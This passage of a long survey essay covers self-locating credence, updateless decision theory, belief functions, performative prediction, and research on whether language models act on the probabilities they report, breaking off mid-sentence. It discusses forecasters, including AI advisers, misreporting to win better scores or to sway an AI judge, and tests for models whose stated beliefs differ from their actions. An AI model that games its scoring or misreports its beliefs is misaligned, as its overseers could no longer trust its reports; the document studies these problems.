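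His anthropic decision theory extends the idea to agents who aren't identical. A "linking" is a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For identical copies, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" isn't, because copies who believed it would reason in the same way and decide alike. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities. But agents who differ may disagree about how to share the gains from cooperating, so the theory needs a separate rule for dividing them.

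### What is a self-locating credence about?

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that for one kind of self-locating belief there is no unanswered question, even if Beauty still feels that she has left one. Elga's character Dr Evil, for example, learns that a duplicate of him exists with exactly the same experiences. Both men exist, and once we have listed all the physical facts about both, no further process has put "him" into one body or the other. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty and denies that rationality requires any particular credences about it. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is faces a different kind of uncertainty. Processes in her body determined when she woke, so what she knows about her sleep is evidence about the time.

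Her practical argument uses five copies of one person. Experimenters assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, then keep them in a coma for a year and feed them in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, each bets on her own number before she can learn anything about her size. If they want as many winners as possible, they should all bet on 1, because two of the five will win. But suppose they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, perhaps because they think more of a person is better. If the copy with the 10 weighs more than the two copies with a 1 combined, they should all bet on 10.

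In general, if copy i's winnings get a weight of cᵢ, the copies should bet as if their credence in being copy i were cᵢ divided by the sum of the weights. The weights alone determine these numbers, and no experiment could correct them. By contrast, someone betting on a die may know what she wants and still have to find out how often it lands on six. Adlam concludes that pure self-locating credences, in their practical role, only record how much a person cares about each copy.

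Aiming at true beliefs doesn't help either, because we would first have to say which copies' beliefs should be true. A principle of indifference would settle this by giving indistinguishable positions equal credence. Adlam replies that the corresponding principle for ordinary uncertainty gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities, so it can't be a basic rule of rational belief.

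The attack on indifference is stronger than the argument from betting. The betting argument assumes that a credence is rational if it is rational to act as if one had it, but a copy who bets on 10 for the sake of the heaviest copy needn't be surprised to find that her own number is 1. We can't tell from her bet what she expects to see, or whether she expects anything in particular.

Adlam's scepticism also leaves Beauty with a credence about the coin. Heads and tails are different courses of events, so ordinary standards apply to her credences in them, and only how she divides her credence in tails between Monday and Tuesday is up to her. Adlam suggests in a footnote that this makes the double halfers right.

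### Beliefs that don't answer to bets

Christiano also answers the calculator bet without using updated credences, since he sees updating as a description of the calculation, not an input to it. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* attributes this kind of argument to a view it calls pragmatism. A pragmatist endorses a rule for updating self-locating beliefs only if she uses it to make choices and those choices meet standards such as avoiding Dutch books. She sees no other reason to prefer one rule to another.

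DiGiovanni replies that it matters when the agent gets to choose. A thirder who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) loses £5 to Briggs's Dutch book, through one bet on Sunday and another on waking. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she can't, she wakes up thinking tails is likely enough to make the second bet worthwhile. DiGiovanni sees no mistake in taking it then, even though she will lose £5 overall. EDT ranks only the available acts, and a commitment makes some acts unavailable. Critics may object that she doesn't really use a belief if she binds herself not to act on it, but he answers that she uses it whenever she has a decision to make.

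He also argues that refusing to update can cost an agent money. Ten people enter a room, and God tosses a fair coin. On heads, he gives a red jacket to one of them at random, and on tails, he gives one to everybody. Each person in a red jacket can then take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who doesn't treat her jacket as evidence, and cares only about her own money, values the bet at ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2, so she accepts. But before the toss, the plan to accept was worth ½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25, because she had only a one in ten chance of getting a jacket on heads. If she updates on her jacket, her credence in heads falls to 1/11 and she refuses the bet.

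Whether updating leads to good bets therefore depends on a person's decision theory and on how much she cares about others in her position. DiGiovanni finds it bizarre that her confidence about a coin should change when she becomes less selfish or starts to doubt EDT. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is surprised that some writers adjust their theory of belief "in order to bet a particular way" when they could simply bet that way. For example, a halfer can bet as if heads had probability 1/3 and still think heads and tails equally likely when she goes to look at the coin.

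### Paying after the coin has landed

If belief and choice can separate this far, an agent might even choose as if she didn't know something she knows. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a perfectly honest being called Omega that can predict people's decisions. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega now tells you all this, adds that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

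Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. Nesov rules out the usual reasons to pay anyway. You had no chance to commit yourself, you will never meet Omega again, and the coin was deterministic, so there is no parallel world in which it landed heads.

If you treat this as a simple bet, you should pay only if the probability of heads is above about 1%. Your credence in heads is 0, so you should refuse. If you choose updatelessly, by following the policy that was best ex ante, you should pay, as if heads still had probability 1/2. Unlike thirders and halfers, who disagree about what Beauty should believe, both sides here agree that the coin landed tails. They disagree only about whether that knowledge should affect the choice.

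One commenter defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had told you it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted you would refuse to pay if the coin landed tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays on tails. The obvious reply is that you already know the coin didn't land heads.

Another commenter offers a more realistic case. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has only two tickets left, at $100 each. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Many people would pay him. But you have a continuing friendship with Bob, and he might have handed over the prize even if you were someone who wouldn't repay him.

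Another objection involves No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet one of the two, and the probability that it is No-mega is p. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. If you disregard No-mega because you have met Omega, you need a reason for using that information but not the information that the coin landed tails. So an updateless agent must specify which earlier state of knowledge she is choosing from.

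DiGiovanni thinks you should commit beforehand to paying Omega if you get the chance, but should refuse to pay if you face Omega without having committed. A reader of his essay asks why the actual history of commitments should matter. The reader argues that someone who resolves today to be updateless could also act as if she had resolved this at 15, since she would have done so had she known about the idea. DiGiovanni answers that ignoring this hypothetical resolution is a mistake only from the 15-year-old's point of view, which she no longer occupies.

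### Evidence on one level, bets on another

The transferable belief model, which dates from the late 1980s, separates a credal level, where an agent holds beliefs, from a "pignistic" level, where she acts on them (Smets 2013, *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*). "Pignistic" comes from the Latin *pignus*, which *Decision under Uncertainty* (2013) translates as "a bet".

At the credal level, the agent divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possible outcomes. The weight m(A) is the part of her belief that supports the claim that the truth lies somewhere in the set A, without supporting anything more specific. When she has to make a decision, she divides each weight equally among the outcomes in its set. The pignistic probability of an outcome x is

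BetP(x) = sum of m(A) / (|A| × (1 − m(∅))), over all sets A that contain x,

where |A| is the number of outcomes in A. The term m(∅) is any weight that supports no outcome at all, and it is normally 0.

Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) gives an example with three economic scenarios, here called A, B and C. The last three columns show how the weights are shared out.

| Evidence supports | Weight | A | B | C |
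|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, B or C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pignistic probability | | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An investor uses the bottom row to calculate expected utilities. A stock worth 49 in scenario A, 70 in B and 2 in C has an expected utility of 0.6 × 49 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 2 = 43.8.

The bottom row loses information. B and C have the same probability, but some evidence supports C specifically and none supports B specifically. This matters if the investor learns that A won't happen. Each weight then moves to whatever remains of its set, so B has 0.2, C has 0.1, "B or C" has 0.3, and 0.4 supports nothing. The pignistic probability of B is now (0.2 + 0.15)/0.6, or about 0.58. If she had kept only the bottom row and updated it in the usual way, B and C would each have a probability of 0.5.

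According to Denœux, Smets uses probabilities for decisions in order to avoid Dutch books. *A Belief-Function Based Decision Support System* (2013) stresses that this doesn't require the beliefs themselves to be probabilities, as long as some procedure turns them into probabilities when a decision has to be made.

The main objection is that the result depends on how we group the outcomes. Denœux shows the problem for a related rule by splitting one scenario according to whether there is life on Mars. If we split A this way, it counts as two outcomes, and its total pignistic probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.68. The fair price of a £1 ticket on A rises by about 8p, although nobody has learned anything about the economy. By splitting outcomes in other ways, we could move the price almost anywhere between 40p and 90p.

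Smets answers that the agent must choose a "betting frame", the list of outcomes to divide the weights among, before she calculates anything. Denœux objects that it isn't always clear how she should choose it. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) considers an agent who knows only that the true probabilities lie within some range, and warns that using the obvious frame would be a mistake. The frame it recommends gives the same answer as treating all the probabilities in the range as equally likely. This is another principle of indifference, so it invites Adlam's objection.

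*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) points out that the method also cannot represent a person's attitude to ambiguity. Someone who knows nothing about which of two teams will win must bet on them exactly as she would bet on a fair coin, even if she would rather be cautious when she has no evidence.

Smets's second level doesn't solve the betting problems in Forgery or Sleeping Beauty. The stakes don't affect how it turns evidence into probabilities, so the bettor in Forgery still gets a probability of 1/2 for heads and still has to notice that her winnings would be worthless.

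Rees proposes a separation that does depend on how often someone bets. He argues that betting odds, not credences, guide rational action, because agents who act on the right odds are safe from Dutch books. But the right odds are hard to find without credences, so he suggests keeping two kinds of credence. Beauty's ordinary credence in heads is 1/2. Her chances of experiencing a heads Monday, a tails Monday and a tails Tuesday are each 1/2, and they add up to 1.5 because she experiences both tails wakings if the coin lands tails. Her "de se credence" in heads is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, which matches the odds at which she should bet.

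The same division doesn't work for the hat players. There is a 3/4 chance that the hats are not all the same colour, in which case one player sees two matching hats, and a 1/4 chance that they are all the same colour, in which case three players do. The expected number of players who see two matching hats is therefore 1.5. Dividing 3/4 by 1.5 gives a probability of 1/2 that the hats are not all the same colour, but the group should bet as if it were 3/4. Rees's second kind of credence therefore isn't a general guide to action.

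### Does a belief need any other justification?

A pragmatist and her critic could make all the same bets and still disagree about whether anything besides those bets can justify a belief. DiGiovanni argues that pragmatists already accept other standards. Christiano, for example, allows principles such as simplicity to constrain an agent's initial probabilities but not how she updates them, and DiGiovanni sees no good reason for the difference. He also asks us to imagine a life that consists of a single decision, with no Dutch books and no long run. It seems implausible that someone living it would have no reason to believe one thing rather than another.

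*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that good performance offers little guidance without further principles, such as indifference or a preference for simpler hypotheses. An agent who wants to choose the beliefs that will perform best has to decide what good performance under uncertainty means, which is part of what she wanted to learn from her theory.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, illustrates the mistake with a friend who plays a casino game because it seems obvious that he should. He can't work out the odds, so he gives high probabilities to the winning outcomes and then cites his expected profit. A pragmatist could reply that a strong intuition about what to do may be evidence of good reasons we can't yet put into words. DiGiovanni accepts this in principle, but thinks the evidence is weak where we get little feedback on whether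 such intuitions are reliable.

The casino example works because the dice have real odds that the friend has ignored. Beauty's credence in heads is similar because the coin has landed one way or the other, and she can want to know which even if nobody offers her a bet. Dr Evil's credence that he is the original is a better case for the pragmatist because, as Adlam points out, an outside observer who knew all the facts about both men would have no uncertainty left.

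## What should a forecaster report when the report changes the outcome?

Some forecasts, unlike Sleeping Beauty's about her coin, can change the event they describe, so a forecaster's credence may depend on what she decides to say. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives some everyday examples. A navigation app may send everyone leaving a concert down the same quiet road and cause a traffic jam there. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and the predictions will look wrong if the help works.

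### Honest reports as fixed points

Suppose that if a forecaster reports a probability r for an event, the event's probability becomes

p = 0.2 + 0.5r.

Suppose an event's chance is 20% if a forecaster reports 0%, 70% if she reports 100%, and 0.2 + 0.5r for any report r. Telling her to report her credence doesn't settle what she should say, because her credence depends on what she reports. Only a report of 40% matches the chance it produces, since r = 0.2 + 0.5r gives r = 0.4. This is a fixed point, and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty.

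A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the report doesn't affect the event. If a report of r makes the event's probability p = 0.2 + 0.5r, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1r.

| Report r | Resulting probability p | Uncertainty p(1 − p) | Error (r − p)² | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
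| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who wants the best score will report 0, even though she knows the event will then have a 20% chance. Her report is wrong, but it makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict.

The forecaster has the same incentive to misreport at almost any fixed point. A tiny misreport adds almost nothing to the error term, because that term is a square, but it changes the uncertainty term in proportion to the misreport. A small misreport in the right direction therefore improves the expected score unless the event has a probability of exactly 1/2 or the report has no influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proves that this happens with every strictly proper score when the probability moves towards the report, as it does here.

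Chan also considers fining forecasters for misreporting. If the expected fine in the example is (k/2)(r − 0.4)², the best report is 0.4 − 0.1/k. This is 0.3 when k is 1 and 0.39 when k is 10, so a larger fine brings the report closer to 0.4 but never to it. Paying a fixed salary and keeping the fine would make 0.4 the best report, since the forecaster would have no score to improve. But someone would have to recognise a misreport, and Chan doesn't know how one would fine an algorithm.

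Chan's standard of honesty is slightly different, and requires a forecaster to report the probability the event had before she spoke. In the example this is also 0.4, but the two standards can conflict. In Chan's second model, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 1/2, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. If the candidate's chance was 90% before the forecast, publishing "90%" reduces it to about 64%. The fixed point is about 78%, and someone who wants to know what will happen should prefer it.

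### How wrong can the best-scoring report be?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error is limited when the forecaster's influence is limited. Suppose changing the report by some amount changes the event's probability by at most L times that amount. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best-scoring report r then differs from the resulting probability by at most L × |r − 1/2|. In the example L is 0.5, so a report of 0 can be off by at most 0.25, and it is off by 0.2. When L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and r is at most L/(1 − L) × |r − 1/2| away from it. In the example that limit is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4.

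In their simulations of yes-or-no events, the worst errors matched these limits for values of L up to 0.5. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 from the fixed point. Errors of this size would matter to anyone relying on the forecast, but real forecasters may have much more or less influence than the simulated ones.

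A different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like if the event has only two outcomes and we know a limit on the forecaster's influence. To see how, let higher scores be better, and let G(p) be the score an honest forecaster could expect if the event had probability p and she couldn't affect it. If her best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it exceeds the resulting probability by

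(her influence at r) × G′(r)/G″(r).

The slope G′ measures how much she gains from making the event more likely, and the curvature G″ measures how severely the rule penalizes errors. An exponential rule with G′(r) = e^(50r) keeps the ratio G′/G″ small, at 1/50 for every r, so the forecaster in the example will report 0.42 for an event that then has probability 0.41.

The drawback is that this rule penalizes a small misreport near 2/3 about 4,000 times as heavily as an equal one near 1/2. An AI system trained with it might learn to be accurate only where the stakes were high, and nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same problem. They also prove that with three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, even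 if we know a limit on the forecaster's influence.

### Choosing between several honest answers

A forecast can also have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how they respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be correct. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. But with the example's response function, announcing that a run is certain makes it about 95% likely and gives a better expected score of 0.054.

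The exponential rule would lead the forecaster to report a probability close to a fixed point, but it would favour the one at 90%, because its scores rise with the probability of a run. A mirror-image rule would favour the one at 10%. Either rule would give the forecaster a reason, unrelated to whether the bank is sound, to prefer one outcome over the other.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider a different aim, performative stability. A report is stable if it gets the best expected score when we hold fixed the probability it produces. With a strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. A forecaster can look for one by repeatedly reporting the probability her last report produced. In the first example, starting from 0, she would report 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and so on towards 0.4. In the bank-run example, a first guess of 50% would lead her to 10%, and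 a first guess of 70% to 90%. Her first guess can therefore still affect the outcome, but she isn't trying to bring about either result.

Prediction markets can have a similar effect. If each trader is too small to move the price much, she has little to gain from influencing the event, and the price ends up close to a fixed point.

Kehrenberg and colleagues say that stable models are easier to find and check, but that the best-scoring model is typically more desirable because it has the lowest loss. This makes sense for an organisation that wants to minimise its losses, but less sense for someone who wants to learn a probability. In the first example, a forecaster gets the lowest loss by reporting 0% for an event with a 20% chance.

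### Conditional forecasts

Sometimes there is no fixed point, so any forecast becomes inaccurate once it is reported. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine policymakers who introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 1/2. The outbreak happens if and only if there is no distancing. Any forecast above 1/2 makes the probability of an outbreak 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. A fixed point must exist if the probability changes continuously with the forecast, but here it jumps at 1/2.

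Boeken and colleagues recommend giving two forecasts, one for each policy. An outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements remain true whatever the policymakers do, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the policy. If people also stayed at home because they had read the forecast, publishing it would change the number of cases under either policy. They prove that if we know only which variables can influence which, we can guarantee that a correct forecast exists only if the forecast has no further effect on the outcome once we know the condition (here, the policy).

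Ordinary scoring rules can still reward a false conditional forecast, because the forecaster may be able to use it to bring about a condition under which the outcome is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues suggest a remedy that scores only the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces, leaving out the event's own uncertainty. Estimating the squared gap without bias takes two yes-or-no results rather than one. If the same report r applies to two independent cases, each with probability p of a yes, and their results y₁ and y₂ are recorded as 1 or 0, then the product (r − y₁)(r − y₂) has an expected value of (r − p)². In the first example this is 0.04 for a report of 0 and zero only for a report of 0.4, so an honest report now gets the best expected score.

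### Advice that someone follows

Decision-makers often ask for conditional forecasts to choose between options, then see the result of only the option they chose. Suppose an expert thinks project A has a 60% chance of success and project B a 20% chance. A manager will fund the project with the higher forecast and grade that forecast by the Brier score, where lower is better. If the expert reports honestly, the manager funds A and her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she instead reports 10% for A and 20% for B, the manager funds B, her false forecast for A is never tested, and her expected score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. She therefore gets a better expected score by leading the manager to fund a project that will probably fail.

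Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically gives the expert the right incentives. They constructed an asymmetric rule that works for a single expert, but found that in a market with many traders, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

In 2011, Yiling Chen and Ian Kash extended the analysis to decision-makers who choose partly at random, and characterised all the scoring rules that reward honesty for a given way of choosing. In these rules, the part of the score that depends on the outcome is divided by the probability with which the decision-maker chose the option that was tried. Frongillo and Kash derived the same result from a more general theorem in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012).

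For example, the manager could fund the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. She multiplies the expert's Brier score by 1/0.95 in the first case and by 20 in the second. These multipliers cancel out the chance of testing each forecast, so the expert's expected score is the sum of the ordinary expected scores for both projects. If the expert is honest, this is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40. If the expert says 10% for A, it is 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65, so lying no longer improves the expected score. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) addresses the same problem for markets.

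As in decision markets, randomising has drawbacks. It lowers the manager's overall chance of success from 60% to 58%, and the expert occasionally gets a score 20 times its normal size.

A manager who won't randomise can give the expert a stake in the project's success. Suppose the expert receives 1 point for a success, minus w times her Brier score. If she honestly reports the funded project's probability p, she expects p − w × p(1 − p) points. When w is below 1, this always rises with p, so she wants the manager to fund the better project and has reason to report its probability correctly. Boeken and colleagues describe a general version, which adds a suitably scaled proper score to a reward based on the decision-maker's utility. In the example, the expert still has no reason to be accurate about project B, as long as she ranks it below A.

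Experts may also care about the decision for reasons of their own. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise. Her weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback if she books the hall. The solution is to choose a payment that, added to the forecaster's private benefit, gives a proper score. If the kickback is £50, the mayor can deduct £50 from his pay whenever she books the hall. She has to know about the kickback to do this, and Boutilier shows how the amount he could misreport grows with her uncertainty about it.

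*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers language models that are rewarded for giving advice. The advice should influence the decision, but not the evidence later used to grade it. It might influence that evidence if an AI judge rereads a persuasive proposal before deciding whether the project succeeded. A larger reward for accuracy can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but it can't fix grading that the adviser can influence, because it raises the reward for misleading the judge by the same proportion. The paper also describes a 2024 proposal by Rubi Hudson to make advisers compete in a zero-sum contest, so that none gains from steering the decision-maker towards a predictable option.

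### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

All these scoring schemes assume the forecaster is trying to get a good score in the world that its forecast helps to create. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI system that has no such aim. This system, the Predictor, learns from a fixed dataset and is trained to match the probabilities that follow by Bayes' theorem from a broad prior and that data. The dataset distinguishes facts from claims, so a website's statement that the Earth is flat would count as evidence that someone said so, not as a fact about the Earth.

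The developers must not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor according to the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. They may add later events to a new dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating publication as an action and estimating what an event's probability would be if the system published a given number q.

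In the first example, a perfect Predictor would answer 0.2 + 0.5q. A separate layer of software, called the Scaffold, would then find the number that remains correct after publication, which is 0.4. The Predictor has learned how the event responds to forecasts, but its training did not favor a report of 0, which would make the event easier to predict.

If there are several fixed points, the Scaffold has to choose one by "explicit, audited criteria". If there are none, it can publish the number that comes closest to being a fixed point. In the bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published, so accuracy alone can't settle the choice. A rule that minimizes predicted harm would select 10%. That seems sensible, but the forecast would then be chosen partly to keep the bank open. Bengio and colleagues require the criteria to be open to inspection, but they list several acceptable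 ones without ranking them, and they leave it to people to decide what counts as harm.

The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with saying nothing. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of harm above a chosen limit. The main safety theorem says that at any point in training,

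probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Among Predictors with random starting settings, R is the largest proportion that are dangerous at any level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this proportion. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to make 10,000 dangerous misjudgements, each with a probability of 1/100. If these were independent, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10^−20,000. They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice the errors might well be correlated, since a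 single mistaken belief about vulnerable users could produce thousands of similar misjudgements.

They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. They also assume that the prior and the data are neutral, and that the guardrail would be safe if it used the ideal probabilities. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

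Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile queries, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It doesn't show that the available data would reveal every serious hazard, that an agent built around the Predictor would be safe, or that several Predictors would be safe together. It only partly addresses the worry that a system might have information that its answers don't reveal. The design is also incomplete, because the paper specifies what the process for separating claims from facts must achieve but doesn't provide one.

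### When people respond to an AI's prediction

Forecasts of human behaviour can be self-fulfilling even if the forecaster has no skill. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online experiments with 1,305 people, mostly using a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had supposedly predicted both boxes. Participants heard nothing about the system's accuracy, and no AI system actually made the predictions.

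In the first experiment, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed that an AI system had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined the contents. In the second, 42% to 45% did so with the AI system and 15% with a random process. Across both experiments, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the certain dollar by 3.39. Human predictors also produced the effect. In a third experiment with imaginary situations such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 27% of the time when an AI system had made a prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

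Naito and Shirado think the AI system led people to treat their own choices as evidence about the prediction, as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. The participants' reported beliefs don't fully support this. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only Box B is worth 3a dollars and taking both boxes is worth 1 + 3(1 − a), so EDT recommends taking only Box B if a is above 2/3. On average, participants put the AI system's accuracy at about 62%, and the estimates were similar whether they took one box or both. Many who took only Box B therefore seem to have made a choice that neither EDT nor causal decision theory would justify, given the probabilities they reported.

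In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. The system always predicted that one group would take only Box B and that the other would take both boxes. The overall accuracy of these predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants changed their behaviour. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The change came from the group whose members the system expected to take both boxes. They found Box B empty every time, so they may have learned that taking it alone paid nothing. Yet 31% of them took only Box B in the final round, after the system had repeatedly mispredicted that choice. In the other group, the proportion who took only Box B stayed about the same. The experiment therefore shows that a forecaster's record can improve by more than eight percentage points without any improvement in its forecasts, but not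 that people generally drift towards whatever an AI system predicts.

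## Do language models act on the probabilities they report?

Many of Naito and Shirado's participants made choices that their own reported beliefs didn't support. Researchers have looked for the same kind of mismatch in language models. Suppose a doctor asks a model how likely it is that a patient has heart disease, and it answers 30%. In a new conversation, she shows it the same records, tells it that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, and asks for a diagnosis. It diagnoses heart disease, which makes sense only at a probability above 50%. There are at least four possible explanations:

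- The model misreported its belief. It acted on a probability above 50% but stated a lower one.
- It has a different utility function. It acted on 30%, but it treats a missed case as more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.
- It failed to follow the stated payoffs. It has no settled preference of its own, but it overlooked the doctor's instruction or miscalculated.
- One of the answers was noise. If she asked again, she might get a different number or a different diagnosis.

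An observer could not infer Mr Smith's beliefs from his bets because his utility was state-dependent, and an observer of a language model faces the same difficulty. But she can ask the model for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other. She can also repeat both questions as often as she likes.

### Two tests that assume no utility function

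Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used this advantage to test GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They drew 200 cases from each of four medical settings: heart disease, diabetes, fever in infants and persistent crying in infants. For each case, they asked the model for the probability of the condition and, separately, to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

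Their first test requires that the action add no information about the truth once the report is known. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The reports are calibrated, but the patients it diagnoses are three times as likely to be ill as the rest. Its diagnoses therefore use information that its reports leave out.

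This test works without assuming a utility function. The agent's utilities may depend on what it does and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the records. If two patients are equally likely to be ill, each action then has the same expected utility for both of them, whatever the utilities are. The agent may choose partly at random, but it has no reason to diagnose the sicker patient more often. (If its utilities could depend directly on the records, any pattern of diagnoses would be rational for an agent that happened to like it.)

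A model that reported random numbers and made random diagnoses would pass the first test. The second therefore checks that choices shift in step with the report. For each action a, let d(a) be how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if she is well, and let q(a) be how often the model chooses it at a given reported probability. As the report rises, the average

sum of q(a) × d(a), over all actions a,

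should never fall. Yamin and colleagues don't assume any particular values of d. They search for values that make the average rise throughout, and the model fails only if no values, apart from giving every action the same one, keep it from falling.

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test. To see how much information the reports left out, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the illness from the report alone, then from the report and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the average squared error of the predictions.

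| Setting | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.9% | 18.4% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Crying | 6.9% | 6.3% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | 1.9% | −0.1% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The gaps were mostly small, except for heart disease and Llama-4. The models did better on the second test. Choices clearly moved with the reports in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama-4's decisions about fever clearly violated the condition. In the other six, the results were consistent with choices never moving the wrong way, but the evidence for a steady increase was weak.

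Unusual preferences can't explain a failure of the first test, because the test allows for any preferences about the outcomes. But a failure doesn't show that the model misreported a settled belief. A model could also fail if it rounded its reports to the nearest 10% but based its choices on more precise probabilities, or if it noticed a symptom in the second conversation that it had missed in the first.

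Passing would not prove much either, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass both tests, as Yamin and colleagues point out. So could a model that simply always reported the square of its credence, giving 0.25 for 0.5. The same patients would still share a number and the numbers would stay in the same order, and both tests depend only on these two facts.

### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

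If a single report is noisy, we can try to estimate the belief behind it from many answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, with 16 prompts about 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to screen the patient.

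Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers to a case. The model's numerical reports vary around z, and its chance of saying yes to a decision rises with z:

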